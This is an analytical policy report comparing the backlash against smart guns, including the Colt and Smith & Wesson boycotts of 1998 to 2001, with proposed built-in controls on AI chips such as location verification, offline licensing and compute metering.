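# The backlash against smart guns and what it predicts for AI chips with built-in controls

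## Smart guns, controls on AI chips, and why they are compared

A smart gun is a firearm with a built-in mechanism that lets only authorized users fire it. New Jersey law calls it a personalized handgun. Development in the United States began with guns for police. In 1994 Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, began working on the problem of "takeaways", in which a suspect seizes an officer's gun and uses it against the officer. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), a survey for the US National Institute of Justice, reports that about 16% of the officers killed by assailants between 1979 and 1992, or 182 people, were killed with a police gun in an adversary's hands. Developers later also aimed to prevent use by children who find a pistol at home, suicidal teenagers and thieves.

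AI chips are the specialized processors that developers run by the thousand in data centres to train and operate AI models. The US government has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but officials have had no reliable way to tell where a chip goes after the first sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Cases like this have led researchers and lawmakers to propose building enforcement into the chip. A governance feature is a function of an AI chip, or of its firmware or software, that lets a party other than the owner verify or limit where or how the chip runs. This report calls a chip governed if it has a working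 feature of this kind and ungoverned if it does not.

Smart guns and AI chips with built-in controls both add a check to a product that already works without one. In both cases, much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, and buyers can usually still get a version without the check. American gun owners, dealers and manufacturers have been reacting to smart guns since the 1990s, while the argument over chip controls is only a few years old. The history of smart guns is therefore worth studying, provided the two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

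### From grip to shot

In Live Science's *What Makes A 'Smart Gun' Smart?*, Donald Sebastian, an engineer at the New Jersey Institute of Technology whose team has built a smart gun, uses a door lock to explain how the technology works. The key identifies the person, the pin tumblers authenticate the key, and the latch keeps the door shut. Every smart gun has some version of all three. Authorization is the check that determines whether a person may use the device, and designs differ mostly in what they use as a key.

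Many smart guns use a radio token, a small transmitter in a ring, watch or wristband. Greene describes a prototype pistol that Colt built in the late 1990s. When the shooter gripped the gun, their hand closed a switch and the gun sent a signal to a device on their wrist. The device sent back a code, which a processor in the gun compared with a short list in its memory. If the code was on the list, a miniature motor pulled a blocking pin out of the trigger mechanism so the gun could fire. This took about half a second, twice as long as the designers wanted. Colt's later prototypes carried the code on a fluctuating magnetic field, which is harder to interfere with than radio. The iGun M-2000, a shotgun from 1998, used a ring that needs no battery. It unlocked in under a quarter of a second and locked again as soon as the user let go.

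A token check confirms only that the token is near the gun, not who is pulling the trigger. The M-2000's ring had to be within two inches of the stock. The Armatix iP1, a German pistol with a matching watch, allowed 15 inches, and in a struggle an attacker may well be that close to the owner's wrist. People who keep a gun at home for protection are likely to store the watch beside it to save time, where anyone who finds the gun will also find the watch.

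The magnetic ring is the simplest design. A permanent magnet on the hand moves the block aside, with no code to match. iGun's developers began with magnets in 1995 but gave them up because any ordinary magnet affected the mechanism. A PIN gun has a keypad on the handle, where the user types three or four digits (Stevenson, 2020, *Smart Guns, the Law, and the Second Amendment*). The owner has no token to lose but must remember a number and enter it, possibly in the dark during a break-in.

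Biometric guns unlock when they recognize a physical trait of the user. In a typical fingerprint design, a sensor on the grip measures how electrical charge varies between the ridges and grooves of the finger, and software rejects any pattern that differs from the stored ones by more than a set tolerance. Moisture, dirt, paint or a glove can prevent the sensor from working. The 9mm pistol from the American company Biofire has both a fingerprint sensor in the grip and an infrared face sensor at the rear of the slide, and whichever recognizes the user first unlocks the gun, according to Luke C. in *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*. Sensors in the grip then keep the gun unlocked for as long as the user holds it, so it doesn't repeat the check before each shot. Sebastian's prototype reads the pressure of the hand during the first tenth of a second of the trigger pull.

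### When the check goes wrong

A smart gun can fail by refusing an authorized user, called a false rejection, or by firing for someone it should have refused, called a false acceptance. Greene uses the broader terms false negative and false positive, which also cover ordinary jams and accidental discharges. There is a case for using them, because when a gun doesn't fire, it matters little to the user which part failed.

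For someone who buys a gun for self-defence, a false rejection is much worse than a false acceptance. An ordinary gun fires for everybody, so a false acceptance leaves the owner about where an ordinary gun would have. After a false rejection they are worse off than with an ordinary gun, at the one moment for which they bought it. A parent whose main fear is a curious six-year-old finding the gun would worry more about false acceptance. The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the firearm industry's trade association, warns in *"Authorized User Recognition" (a.k.a. "Smart Gun") Technology* that owners may trust the lock and leave a loaded gun lying about. A false acceptance could then do harm that keeping an ordinary gun in a safe would have prevented.

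Designers can loosen a smart gun's fingerprint tolerance so that it locks out fewer owners, but then more strangers can fire it. They face the same choice when the battery fails. The M-2000's makers had the gun fail "safe", meaning locked, while Stevenson thinks that smart guns may in the long run need to work as conventional firearms when the electronics die.

For false rejection, Kodiak Industries, which fitted a fingerprint lock to a .45 pistol, reported an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which it said was lower than the pistol's own. Sebastian estimates in Live Science that guns fail mechanically between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times. If both figures are right, the lock adds about a tenth to the failures of the least reliable guns in that range and doubles those of the most reliable. Sebastian also suggests combining sensors. A fingerprint reader that fails once in 10,000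 times and a grip reader that fails once in 1,000 would fail together once in 10 million. That figure holds only if the failures are independent, but a bandaged hand would spoil both readings. It also assumes that either sensor alone can unlock the gun, which would make the chance of false acceptance roughly the sum of the two sensors' chances.

Such claims are hard to test. The US Army's procedure for handguns calls for at least 6,000 rounds. A gun with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would fire 6,000 rounds without a failure about 5% of the time, so even a test with no failures would be weak evidence for a claim of 1 in 10,000. If the gun authorizes its user once per pick-up, such a test would also involve far fewer authorizations than shots. People at a range are also calm and have dry hands. As of 2013, Greene could find no public data on the overall reliability of any smart gun.

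Police officers were most concerned about reliability even before there were smart guns to test. When Sandia surveyed law enforcement agencies for its 1996 study, more than 300 officers replied, and concerns about reliability outnumbered those in any other category almost three to one. Sandia concluded from the survey that the technology must not significantly reduce reliability compared with existing firearms. In 2016, the National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* defined the pistol to include any ring, wristband or token that goes with it, so the pistol is incomplete without it.

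### Three controls for AI chips

Location verification checks where a chip is. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a reply signed with its private key, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. The company that sold the chip, or a government agency, would do the checking. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concerns this feature.

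Under offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable cryptographic licence to keep working at full capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each licence covers a fixed amount of computation, measured by a meter on the chip. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence. Each licence names one chip and carries a number that rises with every issue, so the owner cannot copy it to another chip or use it twice. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) proposes giving the manufacturer or a regulator the power to renew licences. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips, for purely commercial reasons.

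Workload metering means recording how much computation a chip performs, or of what kind. Counters on the chip track a quantity such as clock cycles, the chip signs the totals, and a regulator or auditor checks the signature. O'Gara and colleagues call the counting part "compute accounting" and see a use for it under laws, such as the EU's AI Act, that attach duties to training runs above a certain size. A meter gives outsiders a number that the owner would find hard to fake, but it doesn't by itself prevent any use of the chip.

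These features can produce false rejections too. A congested network delays a chip's reply and makes the chip look farther from the server than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator who cannot rule out a forbidden location could assume the chip is there, which would be unfair to an honest owner with a poor connection. If each chip raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000, a cluster of 10,000 chips would average about one a day, and interrupting a few chips can disturb a training run that uses all of them. A stalled run is expensive, but unlike a gun that fails to fire in an emergency, it doesn't put anyone's life at immediate risk.

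### Who holds the control

The main difference between the two technologies is who controls them after the sale. A smart gun's owner normally keeps control, deciding whose fingerprint is stored or who gets the spare ring. Biofire uses this as a selling point. Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre orders* reports the company's claim that its pistol has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS and takes up to five users. SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* adds the promise that not even Biofire can access the biometric data. A law requiring smart guns would limit what shops could sell, but officials would still have no part in deciding whether to unlock one.

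A governance feature deliberately gives a third party some of that say. Location verification and metering give the third party information, while offline licensing lets it stop the chip from working. A gun owner wants the lock to hold against children and thieves, but a chip designer may have to guard against the owner, who has the hardware, time and perhaps a laboratory. Commercial chip security mostly assumes a less hostile owner. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden it adequately.

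Supporters of governance features object to calling them surveillance. CNAS argues that a location check can confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing its precise position or anything about the work it is doing, and points out that iPhones already contain hardware that keeps unauthorized applications off the phone. Buyers tolerate that much control by a manufacturer. In the same paper, CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency design with a built-in back door for government officials, as an example of what to avoid. Third-party control therefore covers a wide range, and people's reactions to a feature may depend on where it falls in that range.

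### Four kinds of resistance, and who is left out

"Backlash" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. Buyers may choose a different product when this one is on sale. Dealers may refuse to stock it, as two American shops did in 2014 when they dropped the Armatix iP1. Makers may stay out of the business. Organized groups may fight a law that requires the product, or a law they expect the product to lead to, without objecting to the product itself. This last position is the firearm industry's official one. NSSF's *Factsheet Smart Gun* (2021) supports federal research grants for the technology and strongly opposes mandates.

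Resistance from dealers or makers can easily be mistaken for resistance from buyers. If dealers will not stock a gun or makers will not build it, low sales are almost no evidence of what buyers want. iGun, a subsidiary of the shotgun maker Mossberg, had enough parts for about 50 of its M-2000s but shelved the project because market research suggested that few people would want one, so customers never had the chance to buy it. NSSF also cites manufacturers' market research for its claim that consumers have very little interest. It may be right, but it is an interested party.

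Even if a controlled product sells well, the people whose use is riskiest may be the most likely to avoid it, which is a form of adverse selection. Stevenson argues that the owners most likely to have a gun stolen, or to leave one where a child can reach it, are the least likely to pay for a smart gun, while the careful owners who do buy one gain little. If, for example, a tenth of owners account for most of the accidents and none of them buys a smart gun, sales could be high and the accident figures would barely change. He argues this mainly from plausibility, though he also reports survey research in which the owners who said they would probably buy a smart gun already stored their guns safely.

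The same worry arises for chips. A hospital that analyses scans gives up little by using a chip with built-in controls, but a smuggler, or a developer with a training run to hide, has good reason to look for one without them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without controls grows while the controls are still being designed.

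## The first prototypes and Colt's dispute with gun owners, to 1999

The police project that Sandia began in 1994 grew out of a campaign to protect children from guns. In 1983 a four-year-old found a gun in a bedside dresser and killed a 22-month-old boy whose parents were friends of Stephen Teret, a lawyer who later directed a gun policy centre at Johns Hopkins University. Teret had been studying how lawsuits might push car makers to install air bags, and he began to argue that gun makers should redesign their product too. Barrett and O'Connell (1999), whose Wall Street Journal article *Personal Weapon* is the fullest contemporary account of what followed, trace the federal money to a 1993 flight on which Teret happened to sit next to an aide to Patricia Schroeder. Schroeder, a congresswoman who wanted civilian uses for Cold War military know-how, then steered about $650,000 from the 1994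 Pentagon budget to the Justice Department's research arm, which commissioned Sandia.

The stated purpose was to protect police officers rather than children. The 182 deaths between 1979 and 1992 come to 13 a year, and newspapers in the late 1990s gave figures between 12 and 16. Gun accidents killed far more children, 440 in 1995 according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Smart' Weapon Shoots Holes in Gun Rift* (1998). According to *Preventing unauthorized use of firearms by implementing use control technologies*, a paper on the project, Sandia chose police partly because of the takeaways and partly because officers make such severe demands on a firearm. Sandia also had relevant experience from its work on access and use controls for nuclear security. Police were a hard test of reliability but an imperfect stand-in for parents, who probably don't wear the token while asleep as an officer does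 on duty.

### What officers asked for

Sandia spent about 22 months on the study. Its engineers documented what officers wanted, scored technologies against the resulting requirements and used models to demonstrate 14 of the technologies. NRA-ILA's *Smart Guns* (2000), a summary by the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), lists candidates including radio tokens, fingerprint and speech recognition, and devices that need no electricity, such as combination locks.

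The requirements, which Wirsbinski (2001) reprints in Sandia's *"Smart Gun" Technology Update*, are demanding. The mechanism should add less than 3.5 ounces and less than $60 to the gun. It should recognize the user within a quarter of a second, in either hand and through leather gloves, and it should work after exposure to mud and at temperatures from -50 to 160 degrees Fahrenheit. Officers preferred not to carry a separate device. The targets were below 5% for false acceptance and zero for false rejection. A lock that just met the separate 99.9% reliability target could fail to respond once in a thousand uses, even with perfect recognition.

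Two of the requirements conflicted. The gun had to fire if the electronics failed, but an adversary was supposed to need more than a minute, and more than readily available tools, to defeat the lock. If a dead battery unlocks the gun, a thief may only have to take the battery out, and officers wanted a battery they could change in 20 seconds without special equipment. This might not matter much in a struggle, where the suspect has only moments, but it matters a great deal if the gun is stolen or a teenager is alone with a parent's pistol.

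No technology met all the officers' requirements, which Weiss (1996), in *Smart Gun Technology Project, Final Report*, describes as very idealistic. Radio tags scored highest, and guns that lock with a key or combination scored lowest. Five years later, Wirsbinski found that nothing on the market or close to it met all the requirements. He also noted that nearly all the bills to require smart guns would have applied to householders but exempted the police, for whom Sandia had studied the technology.

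### Colt takes up the idea

Gun makers were hostile from the start. At a meeting in December 1994, Richard Feldman, who ran a trade group called the American Shooting Sports Council, objected that the technology would add hundreds of dollars to the price of a handgun that cost $400 to $600. He asked what would happen if the battery died or if firing the gun jostled the wiring. Makers also worried that the research would lead to a ban on guns that were not smart. When the government offered $500,000 to speed up development, Colt was the only company to come forward.

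Colt was owned and run by outsiders to the gun industry. Donald Zilkha, a New York investment banker, had bought the company out of bankruptcy in 1994 and hired Ronald Stewart, a former Chrysler executive, to run it. Zilkha did not own a gun, according to *How An Idea To Develop A Safer, Smart Gun Backfired* (Rose, 2016), a radio story for which he looked back on the project. He expected police to welcome a pistol that a suspect could not turn on them, and parents who had been afraid to keep a gun at home to become customers.

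Colt had a prototype to show by September 1996, and in early 1998 it demonstrated a working device to police and prison officials. It used their comments to build a second version, which it delivered to the Justice Department for field tests late that year. This pistol worked with a device on the user's wrist. The Office of Justice Programs' *Making Guns Smart* adds that the device had to be within 8 inches of the gun and that a whole squad could use the same radio band. An override armed the gun automatically if the electronics failed. Colt therefore settled the conflict between Sandia's requirements in favour of the officer who needs to shoot, which suited police, its first market, better than parents.

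### Stewart's editorial and the boycott

Gun owners' anger at Colt dates from the press conference where the company showed the 1996 prototype. Schroeder hosted the event, at which a Colt engineer held up the pistol and Teret called on the states to require personalization technology in all guns. Richard Miller, who headed the Coalition of New Jersey Sportsmen, an NRA affiliate, told Barrett and O'Connell that his members saw the smart gun as "a step toward a ban" and Colt as part of it. A handful of states, including New Jersey, began to consider laws requiring the technology. Many gun owners suspected Colt of lobbying for these laws, but the company denied it.

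In December 1997 Stewart published an editorial in a trade magazine, *American Firearms Industry*, urging other manufacturers to stop opposing personalized guns and to accept national registration of gun owners. The NRA had fought registration for years, and many gun owners regard a list of owners as a first step towards confiscation. *Unmaking a Gunmaker* (Bai, 2000), a Newsweek investigation of Colt's decline, reports that Stewart thought gun makers were headed for the kind of regulation that car makers already faced. Marc Fontaine, then Colt's second-in-command, said that the company had never backed a mandate and that critics had misread a plea to use technology to protect children. This defence does not explain Stewart's support for registration.

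Six months later, at the NRA's annual convention in Philadelphia, Miller's group handed out fliers calling for a boycott of Colt. The group described the smart gun as "a deadly product" that could malfunction in front of armed intruders, and it posted a widely read protest online. Callers jammed Colt's phone lines, and dealers as far away as the West Coast stopped ordering. Bob Kahn, who owned two gun shops and a wholesale business in California, dropped Colt's products except when a customer insisted. After Colt's side threatened to sue for defamation, the New Jersey group retracted its attack and apologized, but by then critics had found other grievances. Stewart had said openly that he was not an NRA member, and Zilkha had given money to Charles Schumer, a leading supporter of gun control in Congress. (He had also given to Republicans who opposed it.)

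The cost of the boycott is uncertain. Doug Kiesler, an Indiana wholesaler and one of Colt's biggest customers, said that his sales of Colt products to dealers fell by about $1.5 million, or 20%, in 1998. Bai puts the total cost at up to $10 million. Neither figure separates the boycott from Colt's other problems, which were serious. In 1996 Stewart and a sceptical gun dealer test-fired 20 finished Colt handguns at the plant, and 11 misfired. In October 1998 the Los Angeles Times described only "sporadic boycotts" by the most strident part of the gun-rights movement. Kiesler's drop in sales makes a total loss of several million dollars plausible, but I would not attribute the whole decline to opposition to smart guns.

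### The device or the registration proposal

Contemporary accounts differ on what set off the boycott. The Los Angeles Times blamed Colt's work on the smart gun, while Bai blames Stewart's support for registration and the donation to Schumer. The order of events suggests that both mattered. Makers and gun owners had objected to smart guns since 1994, three years before Stewart wrote about registration, so his proposal cannot have been the original grievance. But nobody organized a boycott until after the editorial, which probably prompted it.

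Even among complaints about the smart gun, only a minority concerned how well it worked. Some critics charged that it could malfunction, but someone who distrusts a pistol can decline to buy it. Also refusing to buy Colt's ordinary guns makes more sense for people who want to punish the company or who fear that its research will lead to a law. Kahn said that the smart gun "isn't about safety" and that its backers wanted to disarm America. Alan Rice of the New Hampshire Firearms Coalition, who rallied against Colt, told Rose that people felt the company was betraying its customers.

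Other gun makers offer a rough comparison with Colt. By May 1999 Mossberg had a test version of its ring-activated shotgun, Smith & Wesson was working on fingerprint recognition, and Glock was showing interest in federal research money. Barrett and O'Connell mention no boycott of any of them. This suggests that owners would tolerate the device without the politics, but the evidence is weak because Mossberg and Smith & Wesson kept their work quiet and gave customers little to react to. The NRA's behaviour also supports this view. Bai reports that it first warned Colt off the smart gun but had softened its position by the time Stewart was leaving.

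### The end of Colt's project

Stewart resigned in the autumn of 1998. A company spokesman said that his two-year contract had expired and that he remained a consultant, but many in the industry took his departure as a sign of trouble. Colt continued the smart gun project and replaced him with Steven Sliwa, a former NASA engineer and university president, to speed it up. Sliwa tried to separate the product from the politics by telling the Los Angeles Times that mandating technologies "just doesn't work".

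In May 1999 Sliwa demonstrated the pistol to the Wall Street Journal. He put on the wristband and pulled the trigger twice, but the gun didn't fire. He blamed overheating after about 150 test shots, and the gun worked after a 15-minute tune-up. Sandia had required a life of at least 10,000 rounds. Rose treats the resulting front-page story as what ended the project, and it probably made it harder for the company to persuade police officers that the gun would fire when they needed it.

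William Phillips, whose firm Smart:Links designed the electronics, said instead that he had a newer version ready for market and that Colt had lost interest after the boycott and Stewart's exit. Phillips had a product to sell, and Bai describes Sliwa as obsessed with the smart gun, so it is doubtful that Colt's management had lost interest. Colt was certainly short of money. By the summer of 1999 it owed large sums, its legal bills had passed $300,000 a month while cities were suing gun makers, and its bank refused to lend more. Sliwa agreed to leave and set up a separate company to raise funds for the smart gun, but nobody invested. Wirsbinski attributes the end of the project to technical difficulties and lack of funding. The boycott contributed to the lack of funding, but the project outlasted the boycott by about a year.

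### The gun-control case against smart guns

Some supporters of gun control, by contrast, worried that smart guns would sell. The chief critic among them was the Violence Policy Center, a Washington group that favoured banning handguns. It argued that smart guns could increase gun ownership by appealing to people who would otherwise not have a gun.

Colt's sales pitch supported this objection. Sliwa told the Los Angeles Times that more people would own guns if the technology were available, and that wider ownership would help protect Second Amendment rights. He told Barrett and O'Connell that a third of people without guns said they would buy a smart gun, which meant 60 million new customers, more than all existing owners. The Los Angeles Times, apparently describing the same survey, reports only that they would consider buying one. Even if only a small share of those 60 million bought one,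 that would add many new gun owners.

A smart gun does not stop its authorized user from shooting themselves or someone else. Of nearly 36,000 gun deaths in the United States in 1995, the Los Angeles Times counts 440 accidental deaths of children and 1,430 suicides by people aged 10 to 19 using an adult's gun, together about 5% of the total. If smart guns replaced every existing gun and prevented all of these deaths, but other gun deaths rose in proportion to the number of owners, a rise in ownership of about 5.5% would cancel the benefit. On Sliwa's figures, that is some three million new owners. This calculation is crude and probably too pessimistic. It leaves out killings with stolen guns, some of which the lock might prevent, and the possibility that people who choose a gun for its safety features are more careful than the average owner. But it shows why the critics did not see a safer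 gun as an obvious gain.

Teret proposed treating guns like other dangerous products. He compared them with aspirin bottles and cigarette lighters, which manufacturers can make harder for children to use, and he asked Barrett and O'Connell why anyone would make a gun that a four-year-old could fire. Stephen Hargarten, an emergency physician in Wisconsin, drew a similar lesson from cars, where seat belts and better design had reduced deaths without anyone trying to stop people from driving. On this view, reformers should work on the design of guns because Americans were going to keep them anyway.

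That reply is stronger if smart guns replace ordinary guns than if they merely sell alongside them to nervous first-time buyers. Teret wanted states to require the technology in all new guns, which would bring it to households that would never have chosen it. A mandate would not stop newcomers reassured by the technology from buying guns, but it would prevent more deaths, which could offset any deaths those buyers added. Miller and Kahn had feared such a mandate when they turned against Colt.

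## The Smith and Wesson agreement and boycott, 2000 to 2001

Colt had angered gun owners with a prototype and an editorial. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the two largest American handgun makers, went much further and signed a contract with the Clinton administration that committed it to building smart-gun technology into its new designs. Gun owners and dealers boycotted the company. Its sales fell by more than a third in a year, and in May 2001 its British parent, Tomkins, sold it for less than half what it had paid in 1987. But only a few sentences of the 23-page contract concerned smart guns, so it is unclear whether the technology caused the boycott.

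### Why the company signed

New Orleans was the first city to sue, in October 1998, arguing that Smith & Wesson's sales of guns without locks or other safety mechanisms had cost it millions of dollars. Dozens of cities followed, using tactics that had worked against tobacco companies, according to *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by the gun-control group Smoking Gun. Most suits accused gun makers of marketing and distributing guns so carelessly that criminals and juveniles could get them. Some cities wanted compensation for police and hospital costs, while others mainly wanted safer guns and different sales practices. By early 2000 Smith & Wesson faced about 30 suits.

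A gun maker had reason to fear these cases even if it expected to win. Legal bills had already strained Colt's finances. Once a case gets past the first motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. The cities' lawyers hoped these would prove that makers had long known how easily criminals bought their guns. On 14 March 2000, a federal judge in Cleveland let that city's suit proceed to this stage, according to *Gun Maker's Accord on Curbs Brings Industry Pressure* (2000), a New York Times report. Smith & Wesson signed three days later, though it had been negotiating since January.

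In December 1999 the federal government also threatened to sue. Andrew Cuomo, who ran the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), said he was considering a class action on behalf of the country's 3,191 public housing authorities. President Clinton told reporters that the aim was to change the industry's marketing, not to win money.

Most of what is known about the talks comes from Cuomo's memoir, which Smoking Gun quotes at length, and Cuomo had an interest in how the talks were portrayed. By his account, his staff called five gun makers and only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to talk. Like the men who ran Colt, Shultz came from outside the industry. He had run an office furniture company. He insisted on secrecy, so the two sides met at airports. In February he brought in Paul Jannuzzo, the general counsel of Glock. Jannuzzo disagreed with Shultz that smart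 guns were feasible, and Glock left the talks in early March.

### What the agreement required

HUD (2000) announced the deal on 17 March. Two federal departments, the states of New York and Connecticut, and 11 cities and counties signed it. The local governments promised to drop their suits, and the states and federal departments promised not to bring similar ones.

The agreement, reproduced in full in NRA-ILA's *Settlement Document* (2000), required Smith & Wesson to spend 2% of its annual firearms revenue on developing smart-gun technology. Within 36 months, by March 2003, the company had to include this technology in all new firearm designs except collectors' pieces. Designs already in production were exempt, and the company would have to add it to those designs only if the eight firms with the largest US firearms sales agreed to do the same.

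The 2% commitment was substantial for the company, whose entire research and development budget in the year to April 2000 was $1.6 million. Its sales that year were $112 million, so the commitment would have come to at most $2.2 million a year, and probably somewhat less because not all of its sales were firearms.

The agreement set no limit on false rejections by the new technology. Each handgun model had to fire 600 rounds with no more than six malfunctions, and none in the first 20. A smart gun that wrongly rejected its owner once in 100 shots could pass that test if it had no other malfunctions, but it would fall far short of Sandia's reliability target.

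Other design rules came into force sooner. Smith & Wesson had to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and build in an internal one within two years. Within a year, it had to make its handguns difficult for children under six to operate, for example by requiring ten pounds of force to pull the trigger. Federal law had barred manufacturers since September 1994 from making magazines that held more than ten rounds for civilians, but older ones remained in circulation. The agreement addressed this gap by barring the company and its dealers from selling the older magazines and requiring that new Smith & Wesson pistols not accept them.

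The agreement also tried to change how shops sold guns. Smith & Wesson could supply only dealers who signed a code of conduct. They had to:

- carry at least $1 million of liability insurance, where it was available
- keep electronic inventories and train and examine their staff
- sell only to buyers who had passed a safety course or exam
- hand over one handgun on the day of a multiple purchase and the rest 14 days later
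- stay away from gun shows unless every seller there ran background checks

One clause of the code also covered other manufacturers' products. It barred dealers from selling any magazine over ten rounds or any semiautomatic assault weapon, whatever its date of manufacture, and required them to "sell only firearms that comport with the design criteria of this Agreement." On a literal reading, a shop that wanted to keep selling Smith & Wesson revolvers would have to stop selling any Glock or Ruger that failed the design rules. Because those rules included the smart-gun requirement, the shop might also have had to refuse every new design without the technology from March 2003, whoever made it. The text does not specify how that deadline would apply to companies that had not signed.

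A five-member commission would oversee the agreement by majority vote. The cities and counties would choose two members, and the states, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) and the manufacturers would choose one each. The commission could order Smith & Wesson to stop supplying a dealer who broke the code. A court could enforce the agreement both as a contract and as a court order.

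### Who boycotted, and who organized it

The gun-rights groups reacted within days. James Jay Baker, the NRA's chief lobbyist, called the deal a "futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). He accused Tomkins, which was known to want to sell the company, of endangering a whole industry to do so. Smoking Gun credits the NRA with starting the boycott, but Baker's statement contains no call to stop buying. Gun Owners of America explicitly urged its 200,000 members to boycott the company and to ask their dealers to do the same, according to the Associated Press' *Gun Industry Punishment Probe Grows*.

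The gun trade was hostile too. Robert Delfay, president of the NSSF, called the deal ill-conceived and said Smith & Wesson had promised some things it had no power to deliver. By the end of March, RSR, one of the largest gun wholesalers, had stopped distributing the company's handguns after more than 20 years, and many shops had said they would not sell them. Organizers of some shooting matches told the company to stay away. Its law firm, which also represented Colt and Sturm, Ruger, dropped it as a client.

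Dealers had a commercial reason to refuse, whatever they thought of gun control. Smith & Wesson made about a sixth of the handguns produced in the United States in 2000. The code appeared to require dealers to give up profitable guns from other makers, and to pay for insurance, software and training, in order to keep a brand that accounted for a minority of sales. RSR blamed "the problematic terms of the current agreement" and asked Smith & Wesson to renegotiate. A refusal on these grounds is weak evidence of what buyers wanted.

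Glock considered signing. Just after the announcement, its national sales manager said the company was reviewing the terms, and it risked losing police contracts. By 21 March Jannuzzo had rejected the deal, saying it would try to control consumers' behaviour. His doubts about smart guns had helped lead Glock to leave the private talks, but his public objection was to the deal's effect on how people buy guns. Without Glock or any other large maker in the agreement, the clause that would have put smart-gun technology in all of Smith & Wesson's guns had little chance of taking effect.

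Officials tried to make up for Smith & Wesson's lost customers with police orders. Atlanta, Detroit, Miami-Dade and several cities in New York State agreed to buy only from the company. The potential was limited because police bought only about a quarter of all handguns, and very few of those from Smith & Wesson. The plan also gave the industry a new grievance. Replying to New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, NRA-ILA (2000) argued that such preferences would violate competitive bidding laws. NRA-ILA's *Lawsuit Filed Against Gun Control Conspiracy* (2000) reports that in April seven gunmakers and the NSSF sued Cuomo, Spitzer, Connecticut's attorney general Richard Blumenthal and officials of 14 municipalities.

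American antitrust law allows a buyer to avoid a company and a dealer to decide alone to drop it, but it forbids competitors from agreeing to boycott it. New York, Connecticut and Maryland opened antitrust investigations in the spring of 2000. Miller (2000) reported in *Six State Anti-Trust Investigation Looms Over Gun Agreement Reaction* that California, Florida and Massachusetts were about to join them and that Blumenthal had issued nearly two dozen subpoenas. The Federal Trade Commission began its own investigation that August.

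The Federal Trade Commission closed its file in August 2003 without taking action. It had found insufficient evidence of collusion, according to Agence France-Presse's *U.S. Regulators Call Off Antitrust Probe Of Gun Industry* (2003), although a spokeswoman said this did not mean a violation had or had not occurred. Sturm, Ruger, which was Smith & Wesson's biggest rival, described the boycott in *Federal Trade Commission Closes File* (2003) as a grass-roots reaction by gun owners. Ruger had been a subject of the investigation and stood to gain from the boycott, so its account is weak evidence by itself. But the result of the three-year investigation is at least consistent with that account, and dealers who all faced the same costly code could have reached the same decision without conspiring.

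### How much business the company lost

Popular figures for the fall in Smith & Wesson's sales are too high. In May 2001 the company's spokesman, Ken Jorgensen, said that sales had fallen by roughly half, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. Later histories often put the fall at nearly 40%. The audited accounts in Saf-T-Hammer's *Form 8-K/A* (2001) show that net sales fell 36.9%, from $111,966,272 in the year to 29 April 2000 to $70,662,738 in the year to 28 April 2001. The second year began six weeks after the agreement, so the two years give a nearly clean before-and-after comparison.

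The Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* put the company's sales for "last year" at about $50 million, which the accounts contradict. The figure may have covered only handguns, which made up about 76% of sales a year later; 76% of $70.7 million is $54 million. Jorgensen may also have been comparing handgun sales, or only the worst months.

The boycott caused only part of the fall in sales. By the year the company signed the agreement, sales had already dropped by about a quarter from their 1995 record of $150 million. The whole industry was also struggling in 2001. In ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*, an NSSF official blamed the fall in violent crime, which had left fewer people wanting a gun for protection. Richard Feldman, the former trade-group head who had objected to smart guns in 1994, said that with Clinton gone, gun owners no longer felt they had to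 buy before a new law stopped them. Jorgensen agreed that the whole industry was down but said Smith & Wesson had done worse than average.

Federal production figures make it possible to check that. ATF's *Annual Firearms Manufacturing and Export Report Year 2000* (2002) and *Annual Firearms Manufacturing and Export Report Year 2001* (2003) count the guns each company both made and disposed of commercially during the year, which should be close to its shipments. They exclude imports.

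| Handguns made in the United States | 2000 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson, pistols | 90,406 | 63,235 | −30.1% |
| Smith & Wesson, revolvers | 130,587 | 92,325 | −29.3% |
| Smith & Wesson, all handguns | 220,993 | 155,560 | −29.6% |
| Sturm, Ruger, all handguns | 345,711 | 263,691 | −23.7% |
| All makers except Smith & Wesson | 1,060,868 | 791,419 | −25.4% |
| All makers, pistols | 962,901 | 626,836 | −34.9% |
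| All makers, revolvers | 318,960 | 320,143 | +0.4% |

Smith & Wesson's output fell by 29.6%, while other manufacturers' output fell by 25.4%. If Smith & Wesson's output had also fallen by 25.4%, it would have made about 9,300 more handguns in 2001. By this measure, the general slump explains six-sevenths of the company's decline.

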